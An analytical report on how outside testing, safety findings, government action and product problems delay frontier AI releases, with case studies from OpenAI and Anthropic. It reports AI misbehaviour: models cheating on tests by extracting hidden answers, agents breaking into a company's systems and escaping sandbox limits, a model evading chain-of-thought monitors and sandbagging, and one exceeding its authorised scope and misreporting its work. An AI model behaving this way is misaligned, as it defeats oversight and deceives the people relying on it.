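A short testing window can lead an outside tester to give no formal assessment, as happened with Apollo and Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo received one version of the model on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January, ten days before the launch on 5 February, and it has indicated that it had less testing time than those dates suggest. According to the passage of Anthropic's system card that miclchen quotes, Apollo expected that the experiments it needed would take a significant amount of time to develop, so it decided "to not provide any formal assessment".

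Apollo, which specialises in deception, gave Anthropic and its customers no formal opinion on whether the model was safe, and the launch went ahead. According to Charnock and colleagues, Apollo had raised a related difficulty with Claude Sonnet 4.5. That model seldom deceived anyone in tests, but it might have behaved well because it recognised that it was being tested. Ruling that out takes new experiments rather than faster runs of the existing ones.

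After six days with o1-preview, METR's tests did not show abilities beyond those of the best public model it had evaluated, but METR "could not confidently upper-bound" what o1-preview could do. An upper bound is a level that the model's abilities do not exceed, and safety decisions often depend on establishing one. A model may fail a task because it lacks the skill or because the tester's software or prompt is poor, and testers can tell which only by improving the setup and trying again.

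Charnock and colleagues say that longer access lets testers tailor their experiments to the model and repeat them, which makes them less likely to miss a dangerous ability or report one that the model does not have. A false alarm can also delay a launch, because the developer may spend weeks on safeguards against a danger that isn't there. Longer tests also give governments and customers more reason to trust a company's claims.

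A developer that grants testers longer access risks a later launch and has to assign staff to supervise them. Access of one to three weeks is easier to fit around a release deadline and gives outsiders some confidence that a model is within acceptable limits. Charnock and colleagues think companies could reduce the burden by following common standards instead of negotiating terms each time, and by appointing one person to deal with the testers.

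Their comparison assumes a fixed number of testers, so more days mean more hours of expert work. A larger team could do some of the work in fewer days. OpenAI tried this with GPT-4o by paying evaluators in several cities to be on standby. Extra staff help less when each experiment depends on the result of the last, as in METR's attempts to improve its setup for o1-preview.

More time would not have solved every problem in METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated on METR's tasks more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the answer. METR estimated a time horizon of about 11 hours when it counted cheating as failure, more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours (with a range from 13 to 11,400) when it discarded those attempts. It considered none of these estimates robust.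 METR concluded that the model was not far ahead of others, relying partly on benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the general trend.

Better tasks would have helped, but METR can build those between launches without access to any particular model. For some questions, it needs a different kind of access. METR worries that further training could teach models to hide misbehaviour from the company's monitoring, and it thinks a traditional pre-release evaluation cannot check for this, because the tester would need deep access to the developer's internal systems. OpenAI had already given a similar caution in its GPT-4.5 system card, noting that outsiders can give only limited assurances from tests of a fully trained model, and that testing during development may be important.

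### Models with no published window

Miclchen's compilation includes only models with a published length or date for outside testing. Many other models had outside tests of unknown duration. Nearly all the precise figures come from OpenAI and Anthropic. Google said only that outside groups had Gemini 1.5 Pro for "a number of weeks" in early 2024, and the compilation has no entry for Meta or xAI.

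The gaps in the record could make the known testing windows longer or shorter than average. A company has more reason to publish a four-week window than a two-day one, which would favor long windows. But testers who felt rushed also have a reason to say so, as METR did with o3, and that would make short windows easier to find.

Some testers had no time with a model before its release. In 2025 METR evaluated models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen without the companies' involvement, and it does such evaluations only after release. Goldman and Kahn noted that OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, on the grounds that it was not a frontier model, and that other companies had published their reports months late or not at all. A table made from system cards leaves out models that have no system card, and those may be the least tested.

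Developers also have some control over what testers publish. METR worked on GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. METR says that both sides understood this as a check for confidential material, and that its conclusions did not change as a result. It also says that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on private information, and that the public should not treat the evaluation as robust oversight.

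Launch windows may also cover a smaller share of outside testing than they once did. METR lists two risk-assessment exercises separately from its evaluations of individual models, one from February to March and the other from August to October 2026. Either exercise could have lasted longer than any METR window in the table.

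## Releases that developers held back, restricted or cancelled for safety

Between them, OpenAI and Anthropic have fixed models, restricted access and cancelled a release after finding or fearing a serious danger. For five models, enough dates are available to bound the time lost.

### Two earlier cases at OpenAI

OpenAI announced GPT-2, which wrote unusually fluent text for its time, on 14 February 2019 but published only a small version. The company feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce spam, abuse and misleading news. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model on 5 November, 264 days after the announcement. OpenAI used the delay to watch for misuse rather than to repair the model, while outside researchers studied how convincing the text was and how well software could detect it. In November, OpenAI reported that it had seen no strong evidence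 of misuse.

Anthropic held back its first version of Claude in 2022, before ChatGPT appeared. OpenAI's next case came in 2025, when it twice postponed an open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run. In June, Altman attributed the delay to an unexpected research result that he thought would improve the model. PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* (2025) quotes his post of 12 July, in which he wrote that OpenAI had planned to launch the following week but needed time "to run additional safety tests and review high-risk areas". He did not know how long that would take.

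OpenAI released the model on 5 August 2025, 18 to 22 days later than planned. A developer can't take back an open-weight model or add protections once people have downloaded it, so there is more reason to test it fully beforehand. At release, OpenAI reported that it had tested the model by deliberately fine-tuning it to be dangerous in biology and cybersecurity. Even after this training, the model stayed below OpenAI's "High" threshold. Insiders had complained a few months earlier that the company ran such tests only on older, weaker models. If the tests on the new model filled the extra weeks, testing alone delayed the launch by about three weeks and found nothing that had to be fixed.

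### Claude Mythos Preview

Early results during the training of Claude Mythos Preview suggested a large jump in ability, so Anthropic ran its 24-hour alignment review before giving staff wide access to an early version on 24 February 2026. The review delayed internal use by about a day. The limited release followed on 7 April, 42 days after internal use began, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model. Anthropic was still working on the model during those 42 days, so they don't measure added delay. Most of the evaluations in the system card used the final snapshot, not the early version that staff started with.

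In tests, Mythos Preview found previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and developed ways to exploit them without human help. This skill can help defenders repair software but could also help attackers break into it, so Anthropic gave the model only to partners that maintain important software, on terms that restricted them to cybersecurity work. This was the first time Anthropic had published a system card for a model that it did not release generally.

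A footnote in the system card says the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements", meaning that Anthropic's policy on severe risks did not require it. The policy did require Anthropic to explain how a much more capable model changed its earlier risk assessment. Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. It thought the risk from new kinds of biological and chemical weapons would stay low even if it released the model to everyone, but it was very uncertain about that judgement.

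Anthropic had also loosened the policy that February. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic withdrew an earlier commitment to pause training if a model's abilities outgrew the company's control over them. In the revised policy, Anthropic argued that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections. Two months later, it voluntarily restricted a model, a decision that readers could not have predicted from the written policy alone.

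A safer version of Mythos came out in June 2026 and appears to be the first model of that class to reach ordinary customers. Dianne Penn, a product head at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with it. If Anthropic would otherwise have opened Mythos Preview to everyone on 7 April, the date of the limited release, ordinary customers waited between 55 and 84 days for a comparable model, depending on when in June the safer version came out.

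Anthropic wrote in April that it was developing its next generation of models for general use, along with the safeguards they would need, and that it would use the findings from Mythos Preview in both. It therefore spent some of the wait developing a successor it would have wanted anyway, not just repairing Mythos Preview. Meanwhile, partners could use Mythos Preview to find and repair flaws before attackers had a model as capable.

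### GPT-6 Astra

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while working on a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated, according to Fortune (2026). The break-in affected the schedule for GPT-6 Astra, then in development as Astra, even though that model was not involved.

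OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or reach the internet. It soon restored code execution in a more secure form, then checked each workload before allowing it to resume. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, including some of Astra's training. OpenAI said the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

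A second problem arose in early August. Within a few days, OpenAI concluded from in-house tests and expert assessments that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability in Astra. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published on 7 August, explains that a model is Critical if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target when given only a broad goal.

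OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for a model like Astra even during development, so the company paused any work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began more tests of its safeguards. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had told the government it planned to delay the release. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called the delay possibly the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

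| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | What this held up |
|---|---|---|
| After the July break-in | Paused reinforcement learning for two weeks | Training of Astra and other models |
| 7 August | Reported possible Critical capability and paused work that did not meet new security rules | Astra's development and release |
| 18 August | Said its largest planned training run was still on hold | Future versions of Astra |
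| 28 August | Restarted that run | |
| 1 September | Confirmed that Astra was Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient | |
| 3 September | Released GPT-6 Astra to selected organisations | Wider access, for up to eight more days |

The largest training run stayed on hold for more than two weeks, but the hold did not delay the September launch. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the runs held back for longer were for future versions of the model. Any effect on release dates would have come later in the autumn.

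The limited release came 27 days after the 7 August announcement. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) reports that paying ChatGPT subscribers and software developers were due to get the model "in the coming days". Subscribers must have had it by 11 September, when Siddiqui reported that their use of Astra was straining OpenAI's computers, so general release came at most 35 days after the announcement.

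These figures are upper limits on the delay from the cyber finding. OpenAI had not published a launch date, and Astra might have needed several more weeks of work anyway. Including the earlier two-week training pause, the delay is at most 41 days for the limited release and 49 for general release, assuming each day of paused training delayed release by no more than a day.

OpenAI spent part of August on further tests. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra's training data might have included those flaws, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unreported flaws. Experts also used Astra to target a well-protected browser and operating system, and it produced working attacks on both.

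OpenAI also worked on safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests designed to trick it, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI made Astra refuse a wider range of requests from accounts that looked risky. The company also turned the hardest ExploitGym tasks into a trap to test whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. With its normal safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI credits this improvement to several long-running projects, going back to the choice of pre-training data, so some of it predated the August finding.

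Monitoring can also slow development. After the break-in, OpenAI required automated monitors for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models as capable as Sol used tools, and on 7 August it extended the rule to every use of Astra with tools. With a fixed supply of chips, the monitors' overhead of roughly 20% would stretch 30 days of inference to 36 if all of it were monitored. The actual overhead varies widely between workloads, and OpenAI has not expressed it in days. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that the company also monitors customers' use of Astra with tools, again at "significant compute cost", so the overhead continued after launch.

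OpenAI launched Astra while still investigating one worrying result. Developers often monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, for signs of bad intentions. Astra controlled its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol did and was less likely to write anything incriminating there. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded, both in deliberately underperforming on tests and in certain sabotage tasks. OpenAI judged that Astra was nevertheless less likely than Sol to break security rules.

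### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, less than four weeks after launching GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said that it was withholding GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, but OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour.

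Jain said that GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one on staying within the scope the user had authorised and the other on reporting what it had done during a task (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) adds that the model had tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers.

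Reports differed on whether OpenAI had delayed or cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont, writing for the Associated Press, called it a delay. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cited a New York Times report that OpenAI had scrapped the release, and Gangwar cited a similar report in The Wall Street Journal.

Later releases support the description of GPT-6.1 Astra as "scrapped". OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, and *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) names GPT-6 Astra as its predecessor. *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* (Willison, 2026) also compares GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-6 Astra, but compares the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol with GPT-6.1 Sol. Astra is the only version missing from the 6.1 series. OpenAI did release other 6.1 models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra, according to *OpenAI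 launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026).

Customers who had expected a better Astra in October got one 17 to 47 days later, depending on which day in October OpenAI had planned to release it. That delay is a rough measure of the loss. GPT-6.2 Astra may have been largely a repaired GPT-6.1 Astra, in which case the repairs took up much of the time after September. But if OpenAI had always planned to launch GPT-6.2 Astra in November, it lost an intermediate release and the later one arrived on schedule.

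In a separate security incident, OpenAI's monitors caught a research model using a configuration error to get limited internet access, and the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. It announced its decision on GPT-6.1 Astra during this pause. If the pause covered that model, OpenAI could not have started retraining it until October, which would have left little time to fix and retest it before the planned launch.

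The dates of the pause come from EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, which reports on OpenAI's 18 November statement, *Managing frontier AI risk*. In the statement, OpenAI says it held back GPT-6.1 Astra and other models when it needed more time to meet its safety standards, and that requiring stronger evidence slows its releases but gives it more confidence to proceed. A model and its safeguards now have to pass one review before moving from research to employee use and another before public release. OpenAI does not say how many days these reviews add.

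### How long the tests and the responses took

These cases suggest that running tests takes days, while acting on the results takes weeks or ends the release.

| Model | Tests or worry behind the decision | What the developer did | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Fear of mass-produced spam and fake news | Released larger versions in stages | 264 days to the full model |
| OpenAI's open-weight model | Wish for more safety tests | Tested it further, then released it | 18 to 22 days after the planned week |
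| Claude Mythos Preview | Tests that showed strong hacking ability | Limited it to partners | 55 to 84 days to a safer version |
| GPT-6 Astra | A few days of cyber tests and expert assessments | Added tests, safeguards and security | 27 days to limited release, at most 35 to general release |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Worse results on two evaluations | Dropped it | 17 to 47 days from the planned month to GPT-6.2 Astra |

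GPT-6 Astra fits the pattern best. A few days of testing led to at least 27 days of further work before anyone other than OpenAI's testers got the model. Even in this case, the testing is hard to separate from the response to it, because OpenAI kept testing throughout August to confirm the first result and check that each new safeguard worked.

The open-weight model is a counterexample, because its developer delayed the launch to run tests and the reported results did not require any fixes. Testing alone can evidently delay a launch by about three weeks when a company adds it shortly before the planned date.

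The other three models are less informative about how long tests take. Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview covered only whether staff could use the model, and Anthropic later restricted it because of other findings. The GPT-6.1 Astra case shows that a poor result can end a release, but not how long the evaluations took. OpenAI held back GPT-2 because of a danger it expected but had not measured.

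Not all of the long responses to safety concerns were repairs. OpenAI strengthened GPT-6 Astra's safeguards, but with GPT-2 it spent most of 2019 waiting to see what people would do with the model. Anthropic restricted access, which it could do immediately, and then prepared a different model for general use. Such a restriction lets a developer launch on time for some customers while others wait for months.

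These models are also a strongly selected group, known because their developers found or feared something serious enough to announce. Developers usually announce nothing when tests find no faults, or only small ones that engineers can fix while other launch work continues. The table therefore shows how long the response to a serious finding can take, but it would greatly overstate the delay to a typical release.

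Some of the delay to GPT-6 Astra may also have come from one-time work. For its first Critical model, OpenAI had to isolate its research systems, build new monitors and develop new training methods, all of which it could then reuse. GPT-6.2 Astra has the same Critical rating for cybersecurity, according to EconoTimes, yet OpenAI released it to paying ChatGPT users and software developers on 17 November without the separate first stage it had used in September. Future models could need new safeguards if their abilities grow further, so the next delay won't necessarily be shorter.

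### Whether safety was the real reason

A company may prefer to cite safety as the reason for a delay because doing so makes it look responsible and its model look powerful, whereas admitting to a shortage of chips or a disappointing product might put off customers and investors. Outsiders can't see the company's internal schedule, but they can ask whether another explanation fits what it did.

Critics accused OpenAI of seeking publicity with GPT-2, and the announcement attracted a great deal of it. A server shortage is a poor explanation for the delay in releasing the full model, because people who download a model run it on their own machines. Concerns about quality don't explain the delay well either, since OpenAI had already described what the full model could do and later released it.

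The same point about servers applies to the open-weight model of 2025, but concerns about quality are a more plausible explanation there. OpenAI had already postponed the model once to improve it, and a late project often slips again. But Altman gave a research reason for that delay in June, so he was evidently willing to announce a delay without citing safety. The fine-tuning tests that OpenAI later reported also match the safety reason he gave in July.

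Anthropic said it kept Mythos Preview from general release "largely" because of the model's cyber capabilities, which leaves room for other reasons. Large models can be expensive to run, and a limited release would suit a company short of computing capacity. But if capacity had been the only problem, Anthropic could have charged more or capped usage and let customers use the model for anything. Instead, it restricted partners to cybersecurity work. This makes its stated reason credible, even if the restriction also saved computing power and brought useful publicity.

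OpenAI had several possible motives besides safety for slowing GPT-6 Astra, but saving computing power was probably not the main one. The computing shortage it faced in September may have begun in August, and OpenAI could have used the extra weeks to prepare. But the shortage came from customers using Astra, which OpenAI had launched anyway, and its new monitors made the shortage worse. A company delaying mainly to save computing power would have had little reason to add a safeguard that used so much of it.

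Political pressure was also strong. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it was slowing development, just over a week after Senator Bernie Sanders threatened Senate action against companies that refused to slow down, TechSpot reported. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). So was Anthropic. Both companies therefore had investors to reassure, but Anthropic said that its own safeguards were good enough for it to carry on.

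According to Siddiqui, Altman told staff in September that OpenAI might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. This could reflect real concern, but a company that has already slowed down would also benefit if its competitors did the same.

The safety explanation nevertheless has better support in the public record for GPT-6 Astra than for any of the other models. OpenAI's policy already required safeguards for a Critical model before anyone tested Astra, and the break-in at Hugging Face had given the company an obvious reason to secure its research. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI was disclosing the two new software flaws to the software's maintainers, who could check whether the flaws were real. Days before the company announced the finding about Astra, OpenAI staff had also told a security conference that they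 were slowing research to improve security. The weak point is that OpenAI wrote the policy, ran the first tests and decided for itself when the safeguards were sufficient.

Safety and quality are especially hard to separate in the case of GPT-6.1 Astra. Customers don't want an assistant that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to hold the model back. Cost may also have been a factor. OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional tasks at less than a third of the cost, and Willison notes that its price per unit of text is 20% lower. GPT-6.1 Astra might have looked expensive beside it, though there is no direct evidence that this influenced the decision. The announcement also came at a useful time for OpenAI to appear careful, because AI executives were due to meet President Donald Trump in Washington the next day,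 according to Beaumont.

Even so, Jain named two evaluations on which the model had become worse, an embarrassing admission about a flagship product. OpenAI has also been willing to launch models whose weaknesses are mainly in quality. Keverenge reports that early testers of GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol complained of unproductive loops, tasks that ended too soon and confusing answers. OpenAI replied that some testers had missed last-minute improvements, admitted that the experience could still be better, and released both models.

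## Delays from government review, regulation and product problems

A month of safety work matters little to a developer if its launches often slip by a month anyway. Judging the effect of a company's own testing therefore requires knowing what else delays launches and for how long.

### Late releases in Europe

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), is the largest count of late releases. It covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The researchers compared availability in the European Union and the UK with availability in the US, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each gap. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of the releases in the EU and 7% in the UK.

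The study found 68 cases of delay or non-release. That is probably the sum of the cases in the two markets, since 11% of 375 is about 41 and 7% is about 26. The researchers "tentatively" attributed 56 cases mainly to regulation and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or an unready product. GovAI's summary gives no cause for the other three.

Most of the regulatory trouble came from data protection law, especially the rules on training models with personal data. Products that handle images, sound or live video met more obstacles than text products did. Markeviciute (2026), in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, attributes the whole 11% to data protection, which goes further than the study.

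The UK kept broadly the same data protection law after leaving the EU, yet had fewer delays than the EU. GovAI attributes this to EU regulators enforcing the law more aggressively and taking longer to clarify how it applied to language models. Language support may also explain a little of the difference, because a product built for Americans needs no translation for the UK.

*GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the researchers found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act, which contains the bloc's safety rules for general-purpose models, had caused any of these delays. But those rules applied for only the last ten months of the study, and regulators could not enforce them until August 2026.

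EU users waited only once for the model that then ranked highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores. Anthropic released the web app for Claude 3 Opus in the EU 71 days after the US, but opened the model's programming interface to developers in both places on the same day. UK users never had to wait for the top-ranked model. Meta delayed or withheld the largest share of its releases, about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK.

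Because GovAI compares regions, it cannot detect a delay that affects every market equally. The study records no delay if a company spends three months on safety work and then launches everywhere on the same day, or if it holds back its American launch until European lawyers are satisfied. Regional delays also matter less in a race between developers, because a company may still have launched on time in the US.

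Delays became rarer over the period, and GovAI found none for publicly released models in the first five months of 2026. By then, some of the strongest models, including Claude Mythos Preview, were being released only to selected organisations. GovAI suggests that US national security concerns may now restrict European access more than European regulation does.

### The executive order of June 2026

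On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), that told officials to design a voluntary framework for reviewing AI models before release. Under the framework, the government measures a model's hacking ability with classified tests, and the director of the National Security Agency decides whether the model is a "covered frontier model". The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. The order rules out using this process to create a mandatory licence.

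The testing window lasts at most 30 days and ends when trusted partners get the model. It could add up to 30 days of delay, or none if the tests overlap with other launch work. General customers could wait longer, because the order sets no limit on how long trusted partners have exclusive access.

The order gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to design the framework. The White House said on 3 August that it had finished, but *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that it had not disclosed the document, the measures used in testing, or a starting date. The document was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. No government or developer appears to have published how long a review took under the finished framework, so the 30-day figure is still only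 a formal limit.

Reviews by two governments could take longer if they have to happen one after the other. The White House wants American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the UK AI Security Institute tests them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). If the American review took the full 30 days and the UK institute then took the 20 business days that the EU's code recommends, the two reviews would take about 58 calendar days. If they started at the same time, they would take 30.

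### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic launched two versions of one model on Tuesday 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5 appears to be the safer Mythos-class model that ordinary customers had been waiting for since April, which would make their wait 63 days. They lost access to it after three days.

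On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting or transferring either model. The order, a letter sent only to Anthropic, also covered access by foreigners working at the company in the US, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

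The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers who had got round Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company reviewed the report with the government and Amazon, then trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. The new classifier also blocks more harmless programming requests than the old one did. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards.

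The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Ordinary customers had gone 19 days without Fable 5, a period that Bove (2026) rounds down to two weeks in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

Some of those 19 days were spent on real safety work, but it is doubtful that the danger required a complete withdrawal. Anthropic tested several weaker models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, and all could write the same exploit code. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published on the day of the order, complained that the letter gave no specific details of the concern and argued that recalling models over such narrow bypasses would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. Anthropic had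 an interest in playing down the danger, but anyone with access to the other models could repeat its comparison.

Other agencies often review such decisions, but Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a congressional committee that they had not reviewed this one and that the law did not require them to, S&P Global (2026) reported. A commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspected that the administration was less worried about the model than eager to punish Anthropic after a long dispute over military use of Claude. This is a guess, but the order restricted foreigners' access rather than the behaviour Amazon had reported, so it was poorly suited to fixing a fault in the safeguards.

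The withdrawal came after the models had launched, but Anthropic lost sales and usage as it would have in a delay. A fault can be more expensive when it is found after launch, because the repair can no longer overlap with other launch work. In this case, every day of review and retraining was a day without the product. Pre-release testing had not prevented the withdrawal, although the US government, the UK institute and others had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch.

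### The limited release of GPT-5.6

Two weeks after the order to Anthropic, the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology asked OpenAI to restrict a model before its release. The administration was still designing its testing framework at the time. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model in advance.

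OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it gave GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies whose participation the government had approved (Axios, *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, 2026). Most customers waited another 13 days, until the general release on 9 July (Notebookcheck, *OpenAI GPT-5.6 is here*, 2026).

This is an unusually good measurement of added delay because Altman said publicly what OpenAI would otherwise have done. In a post quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, he wrote that OpenAI was launching a limited preview "instead of the open access launch we were planning on". The open launch was planned for the same day as the limited release, so there is no need to guess when the company would have been ready.

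OpenAI's announcement makes the cause less clear. OpenAI attributed the preview to the government's request and said that such a process should not become the long-term default. But it also gave its own safety reason for releasing in phases, saying that the model was a large step up in ability and that tests could not capture every way people might combine it with other tools. OpenAI also planned to use the preview to find out whether its safeguards blocked legitimate work. Altman's post suggests that OpenAI would otherwise have done some of this after an open launch.

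During the 13 days, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran additional safety tests and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Some of the time went to meetings about a process that did not yet exist. Neither side has published how many days the tests took. The center had one week each to test Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 before launch, with no reported delay. If it needed a similar week for GPT-5.6, starting earlier could have avoided much of the wait.

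People disagree about whether OpenAI had a choice. Axios' source said the administration had given OpenAI a "green light" for the wider launch. A White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide when to release their models. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the treatment of Anthropic showed other developers what might happen if they refused. The timing supports that argument, since OpenAI accepted a restriction it openly disliked while Anthropic's models were still off the market.

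### Chips, unfinished products and weak models

Companies also postpone releases for technical and commercial reasons. OpenAI launched GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025, but only for software developers and subscribers to its $200-a-month plan. Altman wrote that the company was "out of GPUs", the chips that run AI models, and would add tens of thousands the following week. Subscribers to the $20 plan began to get GPT-4.5 on 5 March, six days after the launch.

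A product that is not ready can cause a longer delay. OpenAI demonstrated a new voice mode for GPT-4o in May 2024 and planned to let a small group of subscribers try it in late June. On 25 June it announced that it needed another month, and the trial began on 30 July. If "late June" means the last ten days of the month, the delay was between 30 and 39 days. OpenAI said it wanted to make the model better at refusing certain content, make the product more pleasant to use, and prepare its servers for millions of live conversations. Only the first reason is about safety, and OpenAI did not say how long each would have taken alone.

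Weak performance caused a longer delay at Meta. In May 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that the company had postponed Llama 4 Behemoth, its largest model at the time, because engineers were struggling to improve it enough to justify a release. Meta had first planned to release it in April, then in June, and was now considering autumn or later. Even a 1 September launch would have been 124 days after the end of April.

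A single model can also be delayed for more than one reason. In 2025, OpenAI delayed its open-weight model first for research and then for safety tests, so attributing the whole delay to safety would wrongly include the research time.

### Which causes cost most

| Cause | Example | Length | Who waited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortage of chips | GPT-4.5, 2025 | 6 days | Subscribers on the $20 plan |
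| US government request | GPT-5.6, 2026 | 13 days | Everyone outside the preview |
| US export controls | Claude Fable 5, 2026 | 19 days | All customers, three days after launch |
| Unfinished product, including some safety work | GPT-4o voice mode, 2024 | 30 to 39 days | The first trial group |
| Late regional launch | Claude 3 Opus web app, 2024 | 71 days | EU users of the app |
| Weak performance | Llama 4 Behemoth, 2025 | At least 124 days, as reported in May 2025 | Everyone |

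OpenAI's own recent safety decisions caused delays within this range. Safety tests delayed its open-weight model by 18 to 22 days. The response to GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability delayed general release by at most 35 days after the announcement, or 49 days including the earlier training pause. After OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, customers waited 17 to 47 days beyond the planned month for its replacement. The shortest of these delays may have been no longer than the 19 days customers went without Fable 5, and even the longest was less than half as long as the delay caused by Behemoth's weakness.

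The order plausibly reflects how easily each problem can be resolved. A chip shortage ends when new chips arrive, and a government restriction ends when officials change their minds, which can happen quickly if the company cooperates. Improving a disappointing model takes a research idea, which nobody can schedule. Repairs to a dangerous model are just as uncertain, but a developer can often shorten them by adding a classifier or restricting access, neither of which would make a disappointing model better.

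This ranking could easily change, though, because it relies on one example for each cause. A worse chip shortage could last for months, and a government could keep a model off the market indefinitely. The table also leaves out releases that never happened, because no delay length can be given for them. GovAI's percentages include such releases, so they can't be converted into an average delay.

How often each cause delays a launch matters as much as how long the delay lasts. For regulation, the frequency can be roughly estimated from GovAI's study of 375 releases. If each release could have been late in two markets, regulation was the main cause of delay in 56 of 750 possible cases, or about 7%. There is no comparable figure for safety testing, chips or weak performance, because nobody has a list of all the launches they might have delayed.

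### What a fair count would need

A fair count would start from planned releases rather than announced delays, and would include launches that happened on time. For each release, it would record the target date the company set before any problems arose, the actual dates of limited and general release in each region, and what was still unfinished each week. It would count cancelled models separately.

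The delay from each cause is harder to measure when causes overlap. In a hypothetical launch that is 13 days late, the government finishes its review on day 13, new chips arrive on day 12, and engineers complete a safety fix on day 10. Adding the three waits gives 35 days, almost three times the real delay. Without the review, the model would have launched one day sooner, but skipping the safety fix would not have changed the launch date. The company could still truthfully announce any of the three as a reason for the delay.

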